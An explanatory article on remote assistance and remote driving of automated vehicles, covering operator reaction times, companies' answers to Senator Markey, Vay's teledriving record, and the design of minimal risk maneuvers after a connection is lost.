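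The boxes slowed people's decisions, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps people noticed more of the approaching traffic and waited for a better gap. Waiting is sensible for a shuttle stopped at a junction, but a moving vehicle two seconds from a hazard doesn't have time to wait.

Schrank and colleagues also compared the driver's view with views from behind and above the shuttle. The view had no significant effect on collisions or situation awareness, although the view from above led to faster decisions than the view from behind. Some combinations of view, fog and boxes affected how close the shuttle came to other vehicles, so the best view may depend on the situation. A real vehicle has no camera high above it, so a system would have to use roadside cameras or sensor data to produce the view from above.

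Boxes need very little bandwidth. As a rough estimate, sending 40 bytes for each of 50 objects ten times a second takes 0.16 Mbit/s, less than a thousandth of what the full lidar stream in the Minneapolis tests needed. Boxes help the operator see through fog, but they can only show what the vehicle's sensors and software have already found. If the software has missed a child or misread a sign, the operator has to notice the mistake in the video without help from a box.

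Sending the raw sensor data would let the operator look for what the software missed, but it would take much more bandwidth. Varga and Haidegger, in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, put the uplink needed for high-definition video and lidar at 20–80 Mbit/s and consider 5G capable of providing it. In Minneapolis, however, even the reduced lidar stream typically arrived two seconds late, so an operator on such a network would see more of the scene, but too late.

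Extra views also take time to read. Varga and Haidegger argue that once a network is good enough, the operator's awareness, skill and workload limit performance more than the connection does. They also argue that extra camera and lidar streams can add to the workload unless the display combines them well. In their trial, five people used a surgical robot to guide a loop along a wire. Performance varied strongly with experience, even though the round-trip delay was below 20 ms. The trial did not measure workload or involve traffic, so it illustrates their argument but does not prove it for driving. They still list rare long delays as a problem for remote driving.

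A headset lets the operator look around by turning their head. To avoid the delay of waiting for a camera to turn, the vehicle has to send a 360° view all the time. This needs about 3.3 times as many pixels as a 110° view at the same sharpness. Headsets can also cause motion sickness, because the picture moves while the operator's body stays still.

A camera that the operator can turn needs less data, but the operator can easily forget which way it is pointing. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned the robot's camera to the side for a closer look and did not turn it back. He then drove the robot into the crowd, thinking the camera was facing forward.

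None of these displays shows the cyclist who went behind the lorry before the operator joined. A recording could, but the operator would need ten seconds to watch ten seconds of it at normal speed. *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop* (Reisinger, 2025) tested a related approach with 47 people in a simulator. The vehicle provided information about how the traffic situation was developing, and the lead time before the takeover varied. Extra lead time helped most in complex situations, and adding sensor data to the video also helped.

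The vehicle can give that lead time only if it can predict that it will need help. It can often do this for roadworks marked on a map, and it can create time by stopping before it hands over, as the Newcastle truck did. It cannot give the remote driver advance warning of a child stepping out from behind a digger.

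## Deciding what the remote person may do

A remote operator who needs six to ten seconds to understand a scene can advise a waiting car but can't brake in time for a child. A company therefore has to choose which tasks to give the operator, from answering a single question to driving the car. A late or missing message can do more harm when the operator has more control.

### From answering a question to driving the car

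| What the remote operator does | If the message is half a second late | If the message never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed | The car waits slightly longer | The car keeps waiting or finds another way |
| Approves a plan that the ADS proposes | The car waits slightly longer, and traffic may have moved | The ADS does not carry out the plan |
| Draws waypoints or a path | The car starts later, and the path may no longer be clear | The car stays where it is |
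| Moves a stopped car at 2 mph | The car travels 0.45 m before it responds | The car has to stop itself |
| Drives the car at 26 mph | The car travels 5.8 m before it responds | Nobody is driving, and the car has to stop itself |

In the first three rows, the car is assumed to be waiting for the answer. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) lists four forms of such advice. The operator can correct what the software has recognised, choose a path together with it, set waypoints, or give it a complete trajectory. With waypoints, the ADS still chooses its line and speed between the points, so it can steer round a bicycle. With a complete trajectory, the ADS may only be able to follow the line or stop.

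In these advisory roles, the operator's thinking time matters more than network delay. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.7 m in half a second, but 8.5 m in the 6.1 seconds that attentive drivers needed to decide in the Newcastle truck trial. Someone may therefore be standing on a path that was clear when the operator started to draw it, even with no network delay. The ADS has to check the path again before the vehicle moves and while it is moving.

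When a remote operator is moving a car slowly, "go forward one metre and stop" is a safer command than "keep going until I tell you to stop", because the car still stops if the operator's next message is lost. One-metre commands don't work well for ordinary driving. At 26 mph the car covers a metre in less than a tenth of a second, so it would brake at every small gap in the connection.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

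On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies. All seven replied, but according to Markey's office, none disclosed how often its staff help the vehicles. Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets its remote staff drive the vehicles.

Aurora designs its driverless trucks so that they can't be driven remotely. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's staff cannot control the steering, brakes or accelerator. They make suggestions, which the truck follows only if it can find a safe way to. If nobody answers, the truck performs a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora also gives a security reason, which is that an intruder can't use a remote driving function that doesn't exist. An intruder might still send false advice, so the truck has to be able to reject it.

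May Mobility also bars remote driving. Its agents suggest or approve choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behavior, and the ADS can reject, adjust or delay them. The system blocks expired commands, which should keep an old approval from setting the car in motion after the scene has changed.

At Motional, an agent approves the vehicle's plan or proposes another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pickup area. If the agent can't solve the problem, the vehicle stays where it is and the company may send someone. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. These are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. When Motional answered the senator, it usually had a person in the vehicle. It now carries Uber customers in Las Vegas without one (Broderick, 2026, *Uber,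 Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*), so nobody on board can correct a wrong answer from the agent.

Nuro's remote assistants give "limited, structured input", which the vehicle can override. Zoox's staff can see what the ADS detects and what it intends to do, and can suggest a path. Zoox argued in its reply that delay matters less for advice than for remote driving, because the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without help and would not act on outdated advice that conflicts with reality.

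Waymo's agents do tasks that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car sometimes sends a request even when it could confidently proceed, and it keeps driving or deciding for itself while it waits. According to Waymo's reply, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

### Moving a stuck car at 2 or 10 mph

Tesla's operators may take direct control as a last resort. According to Tesla's reply, the car must be moving at no more than 2 mph when the operator takes over, and the operator can then drive it at up to 10 mph, though another passage in the same letter requires the car to be stationary at the start. The system first checks the connection and the condition of the vehicle. Tesla allows this so that operators can move a car in a dangerous position without waiting for someone to reach it.

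Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

A mistake is less harmful at 2 mph than at 10 mph. In half a second, a car travels 0.45 m at 2 mph and 2.2 m at 10 mph, where it also has 25 times as much kinetic energy. But a car that needs to travel 12 m to clear the lane takes 13 seconds at 2 mph and less than three seconds at 10 mph, not counting acceleration. On a busy freeway, the extra ten seconds in the lane could be more dangerous than the higher speed.

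Tesla's operators have crashed at these low speeds. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three cases from federal crash reports:

- In July 2025, an operator drove a car over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, an operator hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May 2026, an operator who was getting a car out of a dead-end road in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

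The first two crashes happened in Austin with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers on board, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The Houston crash injured nobody.

Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but that would be true however well the operators drove, because the reports only cover crashes. Tesla doesn't publish the number of interventions, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. The cases show that a 10 mph limit doesn't prevent collisions, even with stationary objects. A poor view or a steering error could explain the collisions as easily as delay.

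### Reported delays and staffing

The companies' letters and their later answers to the senator's staff contain the following figures for delay.

| Company | Reported delay | What the figure describes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, agents in the United States | 150 ms | Median, one way | Not given |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 ms | Median, one way | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | Usual range, vehicle to agent | 500 ms |
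| Motional | 300 ms and 80 ms | Vehicle to agent, and agent to vehicle | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | One way | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | | Not given |

These figures can't support a ranking, because they mix medians, averages and different directions. Motional isn't the slowest, although its 300 ms figure makes it look that way. Its two directions add up to 380 ms, while doubling Waymo's medians gives a round trip of roughly 300 ms for its American agents and 500 ms for those in the Philippines. May Mobility's range leaves out the return trip. Medians also don't show the slow messages that cause most of the problems. The "worst cases" probably apply only to a working connection, since delays in the Minneapolis tests reached four seconds.

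The senator had asked how long it takes for a person to begin dealing with a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle takes to act on that person's input. Most companies that gave a number reported the transmission time instead. Waymo described the whole wait for advice, but only as "a matter of seconds" on average. Tesla gave no figure, although delay matters most for it because it is the only one of the seven companies whose remote operators drive.

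Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. This ratio is less alarming than it would be for remote monitoring, because the agents don't watch the cars continuously, but it does limit how much help they can give. In a week, the agents work a total of about 11,760 hours and the fleet drives more than 4 million miles. Even if the agents never paused, they could spend an average of at most about 10.6 seconds per mile. That would allow a 20-second session every two miles or every hundred, so the staffing figures can't replace the missing data on how often the cars need help.

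About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars drive and leaves emergencies to a team in the United States. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticised both the distance and the licensing. The distance is the weaker objection, because it adds a tenth of a second each way, while an agent needs seconds to read the scene. It matters more whether the agent understands an American school bus or a hand signal.

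Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's take ten minutes off after every 75 minutes of work. Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* that a bill in Washington, D.C., would let the city limit remote operators' hours and set the ratio of operators to vehicles.

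### The case for remote driving

Vay, a company from Berlin, has built a business on remote driving. Vay (2026) says that in Las Vegas, a remote driver brings an electric rental car to the customer, who then drives it normally. When the customer gets out, a remote driver takes over again. No customer is in the car during remote driving, but other road users are still at risk.

This arrangement avoids several of the problems described so far. The remote driver has followed the trip from the start, so they don't have to take over suddenly or work out what has just happened. According to Vay's *Our teledriving first approach*, the driver performs the entire driving task and hears traffic through headphones. The station also displays the current delay, which is useful because drivers in the Swedish experiments often failed to notice it.

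The company also chooses where and how fast to drive. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analyzes a training program in which Vay used only streets with adequate mobile coverage and a speed limit of 35 mph or less, in daylight and without rain, snow or ice. Vay's cars could drive at up to 26 mph, according to NVIDIA's *Driving Mobility Forward, Vay Brings Advanced Automotive Solutions to Roads*. They use redundant mobile networks and stop automatically if the connection fails, as Vay's *Background information on the TÜV SÜD endorsement* describes.

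On-board emergency braking would strengthen the case further. Hans and Walter describe "shared control", in which a person steers remotely but the vehicle overrides an input that would cause a collision. At 26 mph, as at 50 km/h in the earlier example, an on-board system would stop the car in about half the distance that a remote driver needs. If the system detects the child in time, whether the car hits the child no longer depends on the remote driver's delay.

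But this also makes the two designs more alike, because a remotely driven car that can recognise a child and brake already has part of an ADS, and its safety depends on that part. Emergency braking doesn't resolve every objection, because it can't show a remote driver who has the right of way or correct a misjudged gap in oncoming traffic.

Hans, who works for Vay, and Walter make a further argument for remote driving as a backup for automated trucks. A remote assistant can only help an ADS on a road it is able to drive, and usually has to wait until the truck has stopped. If the lane markings are missing for several miles, the truck might have to stop and ask for help repeatedly. A remote driver could take over before the difficult stretch and drive all of it. The ADS might then handle the freeway, and a remote driver might handle the streets between the freeway and the depot.

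Hans and Walter argue from one trucking example, without an experiment. They concede that there is usually too little time to hand over when another road user causes the problem, so the ADS must resolve most of those situations itself. They leave the question of when a remote driver can safely take over a moving vehicle for future research, though much of the claimed advantage depends on the answer. Their case is therefore most convincing for long, confusing stretches of road where nothing changes quickly and the truck can stop before the handover.

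### What Vay's operating record can prove

Hans and Adamy provide the most detailed record. They analyzed 14,292 km of remote driving by 25 people on public roads in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. A safety driver in the car intervened 183 times because of the remote driver's mistakes, an average of once every 78 km. The table shows the three largest groups of mistakes, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

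| | Under 200 km of experience | 200–800 km of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 4,133 km | 10,159 km |
| Braked too late for a sign or signal | 27 | 8 |
| Left the lane | 34 | 7 |
| Failed to respond in time to road users or obstacles | 49 | 20 |
| Distance per intervention of these kinds | 38 km | 290 km |

The drivers had all already completed a training course, so the improvement came from additional practice. Most of it came within the first 400 km. Some of it may also reflect which drivers stayed. All 25 contributed to the first 200 km, but only 16 contributed to the distance from 500 to 800 km. If the weaker drivers left early, the average would improve even if nobody learned anything.

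Low speed also doesn't seem to be enough to prevent mistakes. About 61% of the failures to respond to road users or obstacles happened below 6 mph, and two thirds of all such failures happened at intersections and junctions. A driver may have little trouble stopping a slow car, but still has to see round the corner and judge the traffic.

Hans and Adamy studied interventions rather than crashes, and could not tell how many of these situations would have become dangerous. The safety drivers may have been cautious. But the analysis also excludes interventions caused by technical failures, so it can't show how often the connection failed or how well the cars responded. The analysis supports the claim that people learn to drive remotely, but not that remote driving is as safe as driving from the driver's seat.

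Vay now operates without safety drivers. Vay's *In this edition* reports more than 100,000 customer trips in Las Vegas, but gives neither the distance driven remotely nor the number of crashes. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* (2025), a conference preview, claims that two years of operation without safety drivers confirmed that the concept is safe, but gives no incident rate to support this. An endorsement from the inspection company TÜV SÜD covers the functional safety and cybersecurity of the system's design, not its results on the road.

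Even 100,000 trips without a serious injury would not show that remote driving is as safe as ordinary driving. If each trip included 5 km of remote driving, the total would be 500,000 km, or about 310,000 miles. By the statistical "rule of three", the true rate could still be as high as 3 serious injuries in that distance, or about one per 100,000 miles, at the usual 95% confidence level. The rate for ordinary drivers is far lower. Waymo's claim of 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers is based on 127 million miles, roughly 400 times as much driving.

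A single complaint is weak evidence against remote driving. Hoodline's *Vegas Cabbie* (2026) repeats a taxi driver's claim that a remotely driven Vay car ran a red light and crossed in front of the taxi, which had a dashboard camera. Customers also drive Vay's cars, so an investigator would first have to establish who was driving. But safety drivers had to intervene 14 times in the training data as a light turned red, so this type of mistake is at least known to happen.

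Koopman assessed the launch in *Vay deployment of tele-driven cars* (2024) and concluded that the company had done some of its safety work but still had questions to answer, including exactly what the car does when communication fails. Publishing the distance driven remotely, the crashes and the number of connection losses would be more informative than another total of customer trips.

### Whether advice can cause a crash

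Companies whose remote staff only give advice say this advice plays no part in urgent driving. Waymo wrote that remote assistance isn't designed to help with real-time collision avoidance, and Aurora wrote that its trucks operate safely without remote staff. With these designs, the vehicle should still be able to protect itself if a message is late or missing.

In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that a remote person affects safety if their decision can harm someone, whether or not they have a steering wheel. An assistant may have to interpret a traffic light, decide whether a shape is a person, allow a car to enter the opposing lane, or judge whether it is safe for the car to move after it has hit a pedestrian. A driver who got any of these wrong could kill someone, and Koopman sees no reason to treat the same decision as harmless advice when a remote assistant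 makes it.

His real example is from January 2024, when a Waymo car entered an intersection on a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car. Nobody reported an injury. A second example is the school bus case in Austin, in which a car drove on after an agent gave it a wrong answer.

The companies could help settle the dispute by reporting how often advice contributes to crashes and near misses, as Markey asked them to do. Motional said advice had contributed to none. Waymo and May Mobility declined to give details, calling them confidential. Aurora repeated that its staff only advise, which doesn't settle the question because advice can contribute to a crash even if the ADS performs the maneuver.

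Koopman also objects to how this arrangement divides responsibility. If the assistant isn't driving and the computer can't be punished, perhaps nobody is accountable for a fatal mistake. Companies would then have an incentive to hire the cheapest staff. He would make the manufacturer responsible whenever its computer accepts bad advice, because holding only the assistant responsible could make a low-paid worker the scapegoat for a poor system. He would also require assistants to have a suitable driving licence and regular skill tests, and would require records of who gave each answer.

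His argument means that a company can't exclude a remote assistant's advice from its safety analysis just because the software steers. It doesn't imply that remote assistance is as risky as remote driving. An assistant can usually take longer to answer, and the vehicle keeps its own collision avoidance.

### When the software can reject bad advice

All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Whether a vehicle can do so depends on the information it already has. If an agent draws a path through a parked van, the sensors detect the van and the ADS can reject the path. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. The agent's picture didn't need to be current, because the car could check the advice against its own measurements.

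A traffic light is harder. Suppose the ADS estimates a probability $p$ that the light is red, and an agent who gives the right answer 99% of the time reports that it is green. If the agent's errors are independent of the software's, the probability that the light is really red becomes

$$P(\text{red after the answer "green"}) = \frac{0.01\,p}{0.01\,p + 0.99\,(1-p)}.$$

If the ADS had calculated a 99.9% probability that the light was red, that probability should still be 91% after the agent says it isn't, and the car should not go. If the ADS had calculated only 50%, the probability falls to 1%, and the agent's answer practically determines what the car does. The software then has no good reason to reject the answer on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

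The ADS is most likely to need an answer when it is uncertain, which is also when it is least able to recognise a wrong one. This problem remains even if, as Waymo observes, its cars resolve most requests themselves, because the requests left for the agents are probably the more difficult ones. The agent and the software may also make the same mistakes, since sun in the camera can mislead both.

| Advice | What the ADS can check | What it may be unable to check |
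|---|---|---|
| "Follow this path" | Whether detected objects block the path | Whether wet concrete will bear the car's weight |
| "The light is green" | Whether cross traffic is approaching | The color of the light it failed to recognise |
| "That object is an empty bag" | Its size and movement | Whether something solid is inside |
| "Use the opposing lane" | Oncoming traffic within sensor range | Traffic beyond a bend |
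| "You can move after the collision" | The space around the car | Whether someone is trapped underneath |

Collision avoidance can limit the harm from a wrong answer, especially if the car proceeds slowly and keeps checking, but it can't always prevent that harm. In Koopman's red-light case, the moped rider fell without reported contact with the car. A car that only checks for an imminent impact can still frighten another road user into a crash by entering an intersection when it shouldn't.

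A second agent could check answers that the car can't verify, such as permission to pass a red light or to move after hitting someone. If each agent were wrong once in 100 answers and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. Two people looking at the same blurred picture will make the same mistake more often than that, so the second agent should have another camera view or a recording of the previous few seconds. Both agents need to be able to answer "I can't tell", in which case the car has to stay where it is or find another route.

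## Designing the maneuver that brings the vehicle to a stop

If no answer comes, a stationary car can stay where it is, but a moving car has to bring itself to a stop. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what starts that maneuver, where it ends and which part of the vehicle performs it.

### What starts the maneuver

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024), the standard for minimal risk maneuvers, gives three examples of events that can start one: the ADS or another part of the vehicle fails, the ADS is about to leave its ODD, or, at Level 3, the person responsible doesn't respond to a request to take over. A temporary stop within the ODD doesn't count as a minimal risk maneuver. ISO leaves it to manufacturers to detect these events because the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. The standard doesn't cover remote operation, so a designer has to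 add triggers for problems with the remote connection.

The usual way to detect connection loss is a heartbeat, a short message that the station sends at fixed intervals, say every 50 ms. If the car receives none within a set timeout, it acts as if nobody is driving. But a one-way heartbeat doesn't test the uplink, which carries the video. On the rural road near Aalborg, the downlink worked much better than the uplink, so heartbeats could have kept reaching the car while the operator looked at a frozen picture. A better design has the car number its video frames and the station send back the number of the last frame it displayed. The car can then use its own clock to calculate the age of the operator's picture to within the few hundredths of a second that the reply takes.

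The same measurement can trigger a stop when the delay exceeds a limit. Brettin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a system whose ODD ends at a delay of 250 ms. If the delay hovers around that value, the system repeatedly leaves and re-enters its ODD. Two thresholds would prevent this. The car could end remote driving above 250 ms and permit it again only after the delay has stayed below 200 ms for ten seconds.

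A sensor fault is easy to detect if the sensor stops sending data. A camera that keeps repeating its last image is more dangerous, because frames still arrive on time. The car can detect this fault if each frame includes its capture time.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane by themselves, with a driver in the seat, on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the maneuver can start no sooner than ten seconds after the request, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it can start immediately. When the system knows in advance that the driver will have to take over, such as at an exit, it must make the request early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. At 50 km/h, driving for ten seconds and then braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes 163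 m. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, it takes 524 m.

A ten-second wait is acceptable because the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving throughout, though it would be too short for many remote operators. Those who were reading in the Newcastle trial took 10.3 seconds on average. A remotely driven car with no ADS has no driver from the moment the link fails, so its timeout has to be far shorter.

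### How long to wait for the link to come back

A short timeout causes false stops, where the car stops for an interruption that was about to end, while a long one lets the car drive on without control. Suppose a link has 20 interruptions an hour, averaging 0.3 seconds, of which $20\,e^{-T/0.3}$ last longer than $T$ seconds. The table shows the result at 50 km/h with braking at 4 m/s².

| Timeout | Distance before braking | Distance to standstill | False stops per hour |
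|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 25.5 m | 14 |
| 0.25 s | 3.5 m | 27.6 m | 8.7 |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 31.1 m | 3.8 |
| 1 s | 13.9 m | 38.0 m | 0.7 |
| 2 s | 27.8 m | 51.9 m | 0.03 |

None of the timeouts in the table is attractive. With a timeout of one second, a fleet of 100 cars would make about 70 false stops an hour, and each car would still drive 14 metres blind before the timeout expired. Real links are probably worse than the lower rows of the table show, because long interruptions are more common than the formula assumes. In Minneapolis, some episodes of long delay lasted more than 30 seconds, which is longer than any sensible timeout.

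Improving the link helps more than any adjustment of the timeout. On the rural road in Denmark, sending every packet over both carriers instead of one cut the 99th percentile of the delay by almost 1.8 seconds. A designer willing to let the slowest 1% of packets exceed the timeout in either case could shorten it by the same amount, and a vehicle moving at 50 km/h would then travel 24.5 m less before it began to stop.

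False stops are also a problem because, under ISO 23793-1, an ADS that has started the maneuver cannot return to normal driving automatically. Each false stop therefore requires a person to release the car, and it also exposes the car to traffic from behind.

A staged response avoids some of this problem. Brettin and colleagues cite three needs that T. Zhang identified: awareness that the link may fail, precautions before control is lost, and an onboard function that stops, pulls over or takes the vehicle to safety depending on how long the interruption lasts. A car might slow at 1 m/s² after a quarter of a second without a heartbeat and commit to a full stop after one second. If the link returns just before the one-second mark, the car has lost less than 3 km/h and the operator can continue driving. But an onboard system has to steer during the wait, or the gentle braking only makes the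 car travel farther with nothing steering it.

### Where the vehicle should stop

The early proposal for ISO 23793-1, in BSI's *ISO/TC 204 N 4732, ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems*, listed five types of stop: braking straight ahead without steering, and stopping in the vehicle's own lane, in the next lane, on the shoulder or in a parking lane. The published standard groups these into stops in a traffic lane and on the shoulder, and sets requirements only for the two simplest, the straight stop and the stop in lane. According to ISO, a second part covering shoulder stops was still a preliminary project in May 2024. The shoulder stop was type 3 in that project but type 4 in the early proposal, where type 3 was a stop in the next lane. A supplier who offers "type 3" should therefore specify which numbering they are using.

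A **straight stop** needs only brakes and a simple controller, but it works only where the road is straight. From 50 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² travels 24 m. If the car is 1.8 m wide and in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, it has 0.85 m on each side, and a heading error of 2° uses up almost all of that margin. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, a car that goes straight ends up 2.9 m to the side of its lane position, in the oncoming lane or off the road. Holding the last steering angle isn't a reliable solution, because the bend may end or tighten. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, expect the car to leave its lane in either case.

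To stop in its lane, the car has to find the lane and steer along it while braking. Where it can't see lane markings, UN Regulation No. 157 requires it to follow a suitable path that takes account of the surrounding traffic and the road. Stopping in the lane keeps the car out of oncoming traffic but leaves it blocking the vehicles behind.

To stop on the shoulder, the car has to cross a lane marking, and possibly a lane of traffic, so it must also detect what is beside and behind it. The United Nations rule permits systems to drive faster than 60 km/h only if they can change lanes during the maneuver. If the whole car doesn't fit on the shoulder, it may stop on the line.

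The regulation's conditions for a lane change show how far back the car has to see. A vehicle approaching in the target lane should not have to brake harder than 3.7 m/s². If it starts braking 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins, and the car's own speed $v$ stays constant, the distance the car needs behind it is

$$S = 0.4\,\Delta v + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2 \times 3.7} + 0.5\,v,$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in speed. The last term is the gap that must remain, half a second of travel when the car moves towards a slower lane or the shoulder. If the car sees nobody, it has to assume that a vehicle is coming from just beyond its sensors' range at 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. On a road with a limit of 130 km/h, a car at 80 km/h therefore needs to see 87 m behind it. At 50 km/h it needs 145 m.

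Braking early can therefore block the way to the shoulder. The regulation normally requires the car to wait three seconds after the maneuver starts before it begins a lane change. A car that braked at 4 m/s² during that wait would lose 43 km/h, and might then be too slow to cross the next lane with the sensors it has. It would do better to keep its speed until it has changed lanes, if the fault allows. The assumptions are less strict for the shoulder itself, where a car at 50 km/h has to allow for a vehicle approaching at 80 km/h, which requires only about 20 m.

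A vehicle sometimes has to drive on to a safer place before it stops, because some roads have no shoulder and some places are unsafe to stop in, whichever lane the vehicle is in. If a car travelling at 30 km/h loses its link as it enters a railway crossing 15 m wide, a timeout of half a second followed by braking at 4 m/s² brings it to rest after 12.8 m, on the tracks. It has to continue until it has cleared the crossing, which requires a map that marks the crossing and an on-board system that can drive that far. If the nearest safe place is one kilometre ahead, the car has to drive itself through traffic for two minutes at 30 km/h, which requires most of the capabilities of an ADS.

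UN Regulation No. 157 calls for stopping in whichever of these places reduces risk the most under the circumstances, including the traffic, the weather and the failure itself, so their ranking isn't fixed. For example, a car with a damaged steering motor may be safer stopping in its lane even if the shoulder is empty.

### How hard to brake and how to warn others

ISO aims for the safest stop the vehicle can achieve, which is not necessarily the quickest. Under the United Nations rule, the car must aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for a very short time, for instance to alert the driver with a jolt, or after a severe failure. The same figure appears in the newer rules for automated driving. A 2026 proposal on the global technical regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, removes the brackets that had marked a 4 m/s² threshold as undecided.

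From 50 km/h, stopping takes 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s² and 2.1 seconds at 6.5 m/s². The gentler stop gives the driver behind about 1.3 more seconds but requires another 9 metres of road in front. That driver needs the time because a lost connection can't be seen from outside the vehicle, whereas a red light or a pedestrian ahead would lead them to expect braking.

A car that can detect obstacles ahead can start the maneuver gently and brake fully only if something is in the way. ISO 23793-1 provides for this by having collision avoidance run independently and in parallel. Without obstacle detection, the car has to use one deceleration for every case, so its designer must choose in advance between a greater risk of hitting something ahead and a greater risk of being hit from behind.

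The car turns on its hazard lights when the maneuver starts. During a lane change it switches to the direction indicator, then turns the hazard lights back on afterwards. Both signals use the same lamps, so if the hazard lights stayed on, a driver behind couldn't tell which way the car was about to move.

### Hardware that still works after the fault

The maneuver has to work despite the failure that triggered it. If only the link has failed, the brakes, steering and computers still work. If the power supply has failed, the car needs to stop on backup power. A driver in the seat can press the brake pedal when the electronics fail, but an empty car needs a second way to brake that works without anyone pressing the pedal. The table shows what each stop from 50 km/h needs.

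| Stop | Sensing | Steering | Computing | Backup power while moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Obstacles ahead | None | Simple brake controller | About 4 s |
| In lane | Also the lane's edges | Must survive a single failure | Path following | About 4 s |
| On the shoulder | Also traffic beside and behind, and free space on the shoulder | Must survive a single failure | Prediction of other traffic | Roughly 10–30 s |
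| Safer place further on | Nearly everything that normal driving needs | Must survive a single failure | Most of an ADS | Minutes |

All four need brakes that survive a single failure, and a parking brake that holds the car without power.

Storing enough backup energy is seldom difficult. Computers, steering and brakes that draw 1 kW for two minutes use 33 watt-hours. Hazard lights and a modem that draw 50 W for four hours, while the car waits for recovery, use 200 watt-hours. Making the backup independent is harder. A blown fuse stops both computers if they share it, dirt on the windscreen can block both cameras behind it, and a mast failure disconnects both modems if their carriers share that mast.

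The stopping system also needs information it can still use after a sensor fails. With a stored emergency path, as in the Safe Halt concept, the backup does not have to plan an entirely new route through traffic.

### Which system should perform it

According to ISO 23793-1, the maneuver is a function within an ADS, not a separate system. It can therefore use the ADS's existing tracking of other vehicles, its road data and its sensors for a lane change. The ADS can also choose a stopping place earlier than a separate system could, because it plans the vehicle's movements.

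Brettin and colleagues propose a dedicated system whose only job is to reach a minimal risk condition. They observe that the standards disagree about who may do this. J3016 names a user or an ADS, ISO/TR 4804 assigns it to the ADS, and ISO 21448 doesn't specify. Stefan Ackermann's doctoral thesis also uses a separate system. The main advantage is that the task is narrow. The system has to find a free and reasonably safe place to stop within the next few dozen metres, but it doesn't have to find the way to the destination, negotiate a junction or understand a worker's hand signals.

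The two positions differ little in practice for a vehicle with an ADS. If the ADS uses one computer for both normal driving and stopping, it loses both when that computer fails, so a careful manufacturer would give the stopping function its own hardware anyway. The difference matters more for a vehicle without an ADS, such as an ordinary car with remote driving equipment. ISO's standard doesn't cover such a car because it applies only to vehicles with an ADS of Level 3 or above. The car could still be fitted with a dedicated stopping system, even if nobody intends it to drive itself for whole trips.

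The automatic emergency braking in most new cars and the lane-keeping assistance in many are not an adequate fallback when a remotely driven vehicle loses its connection. Emergency braking intervenes when a collision is imminent, so it would not stop the car on an open road, and even in an emergency it may only reduce the severity of the crash. Level 2 lane-keeping assistance needs a driver to supervise it, and after the connection is lost there is no driver. UN Regulation No. 171 leaves responsibility with the driver while such assistance is active.

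Companies call in remote operators where lane markings are missing, covered or contradictory, and the assistance is most likely to fail there. If it lost the lane once every 10 km on average, the chance of failure over the 24 metres for which it has to work would be about one in 400. That seems tolerable for a rare event, but it understates the risk at these places because the average covers mostly well-marked roads.

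### When the link fails inside the construction site

The construction site example from the beginning shows how a vehicle with a capable ADS can still have no fallback. The ADS stops at the cones because its ODD doesn't include roadworks. A remote driver takes over and steers the car into the temporary lane at 30 km/h, but the link fails halfway through.

The remote driver can't stop the car because the commands no longer arrive. The ADS is on board and may be switched on, but its designers didn't build it to drive in this place. It might follow the old lane markings into the work area, or misclassify a row of cones as a barrier and brake as hard as it can. It might also stop safely. Brettin and colleagues call this an undefined state because nobody has established what the car will do.

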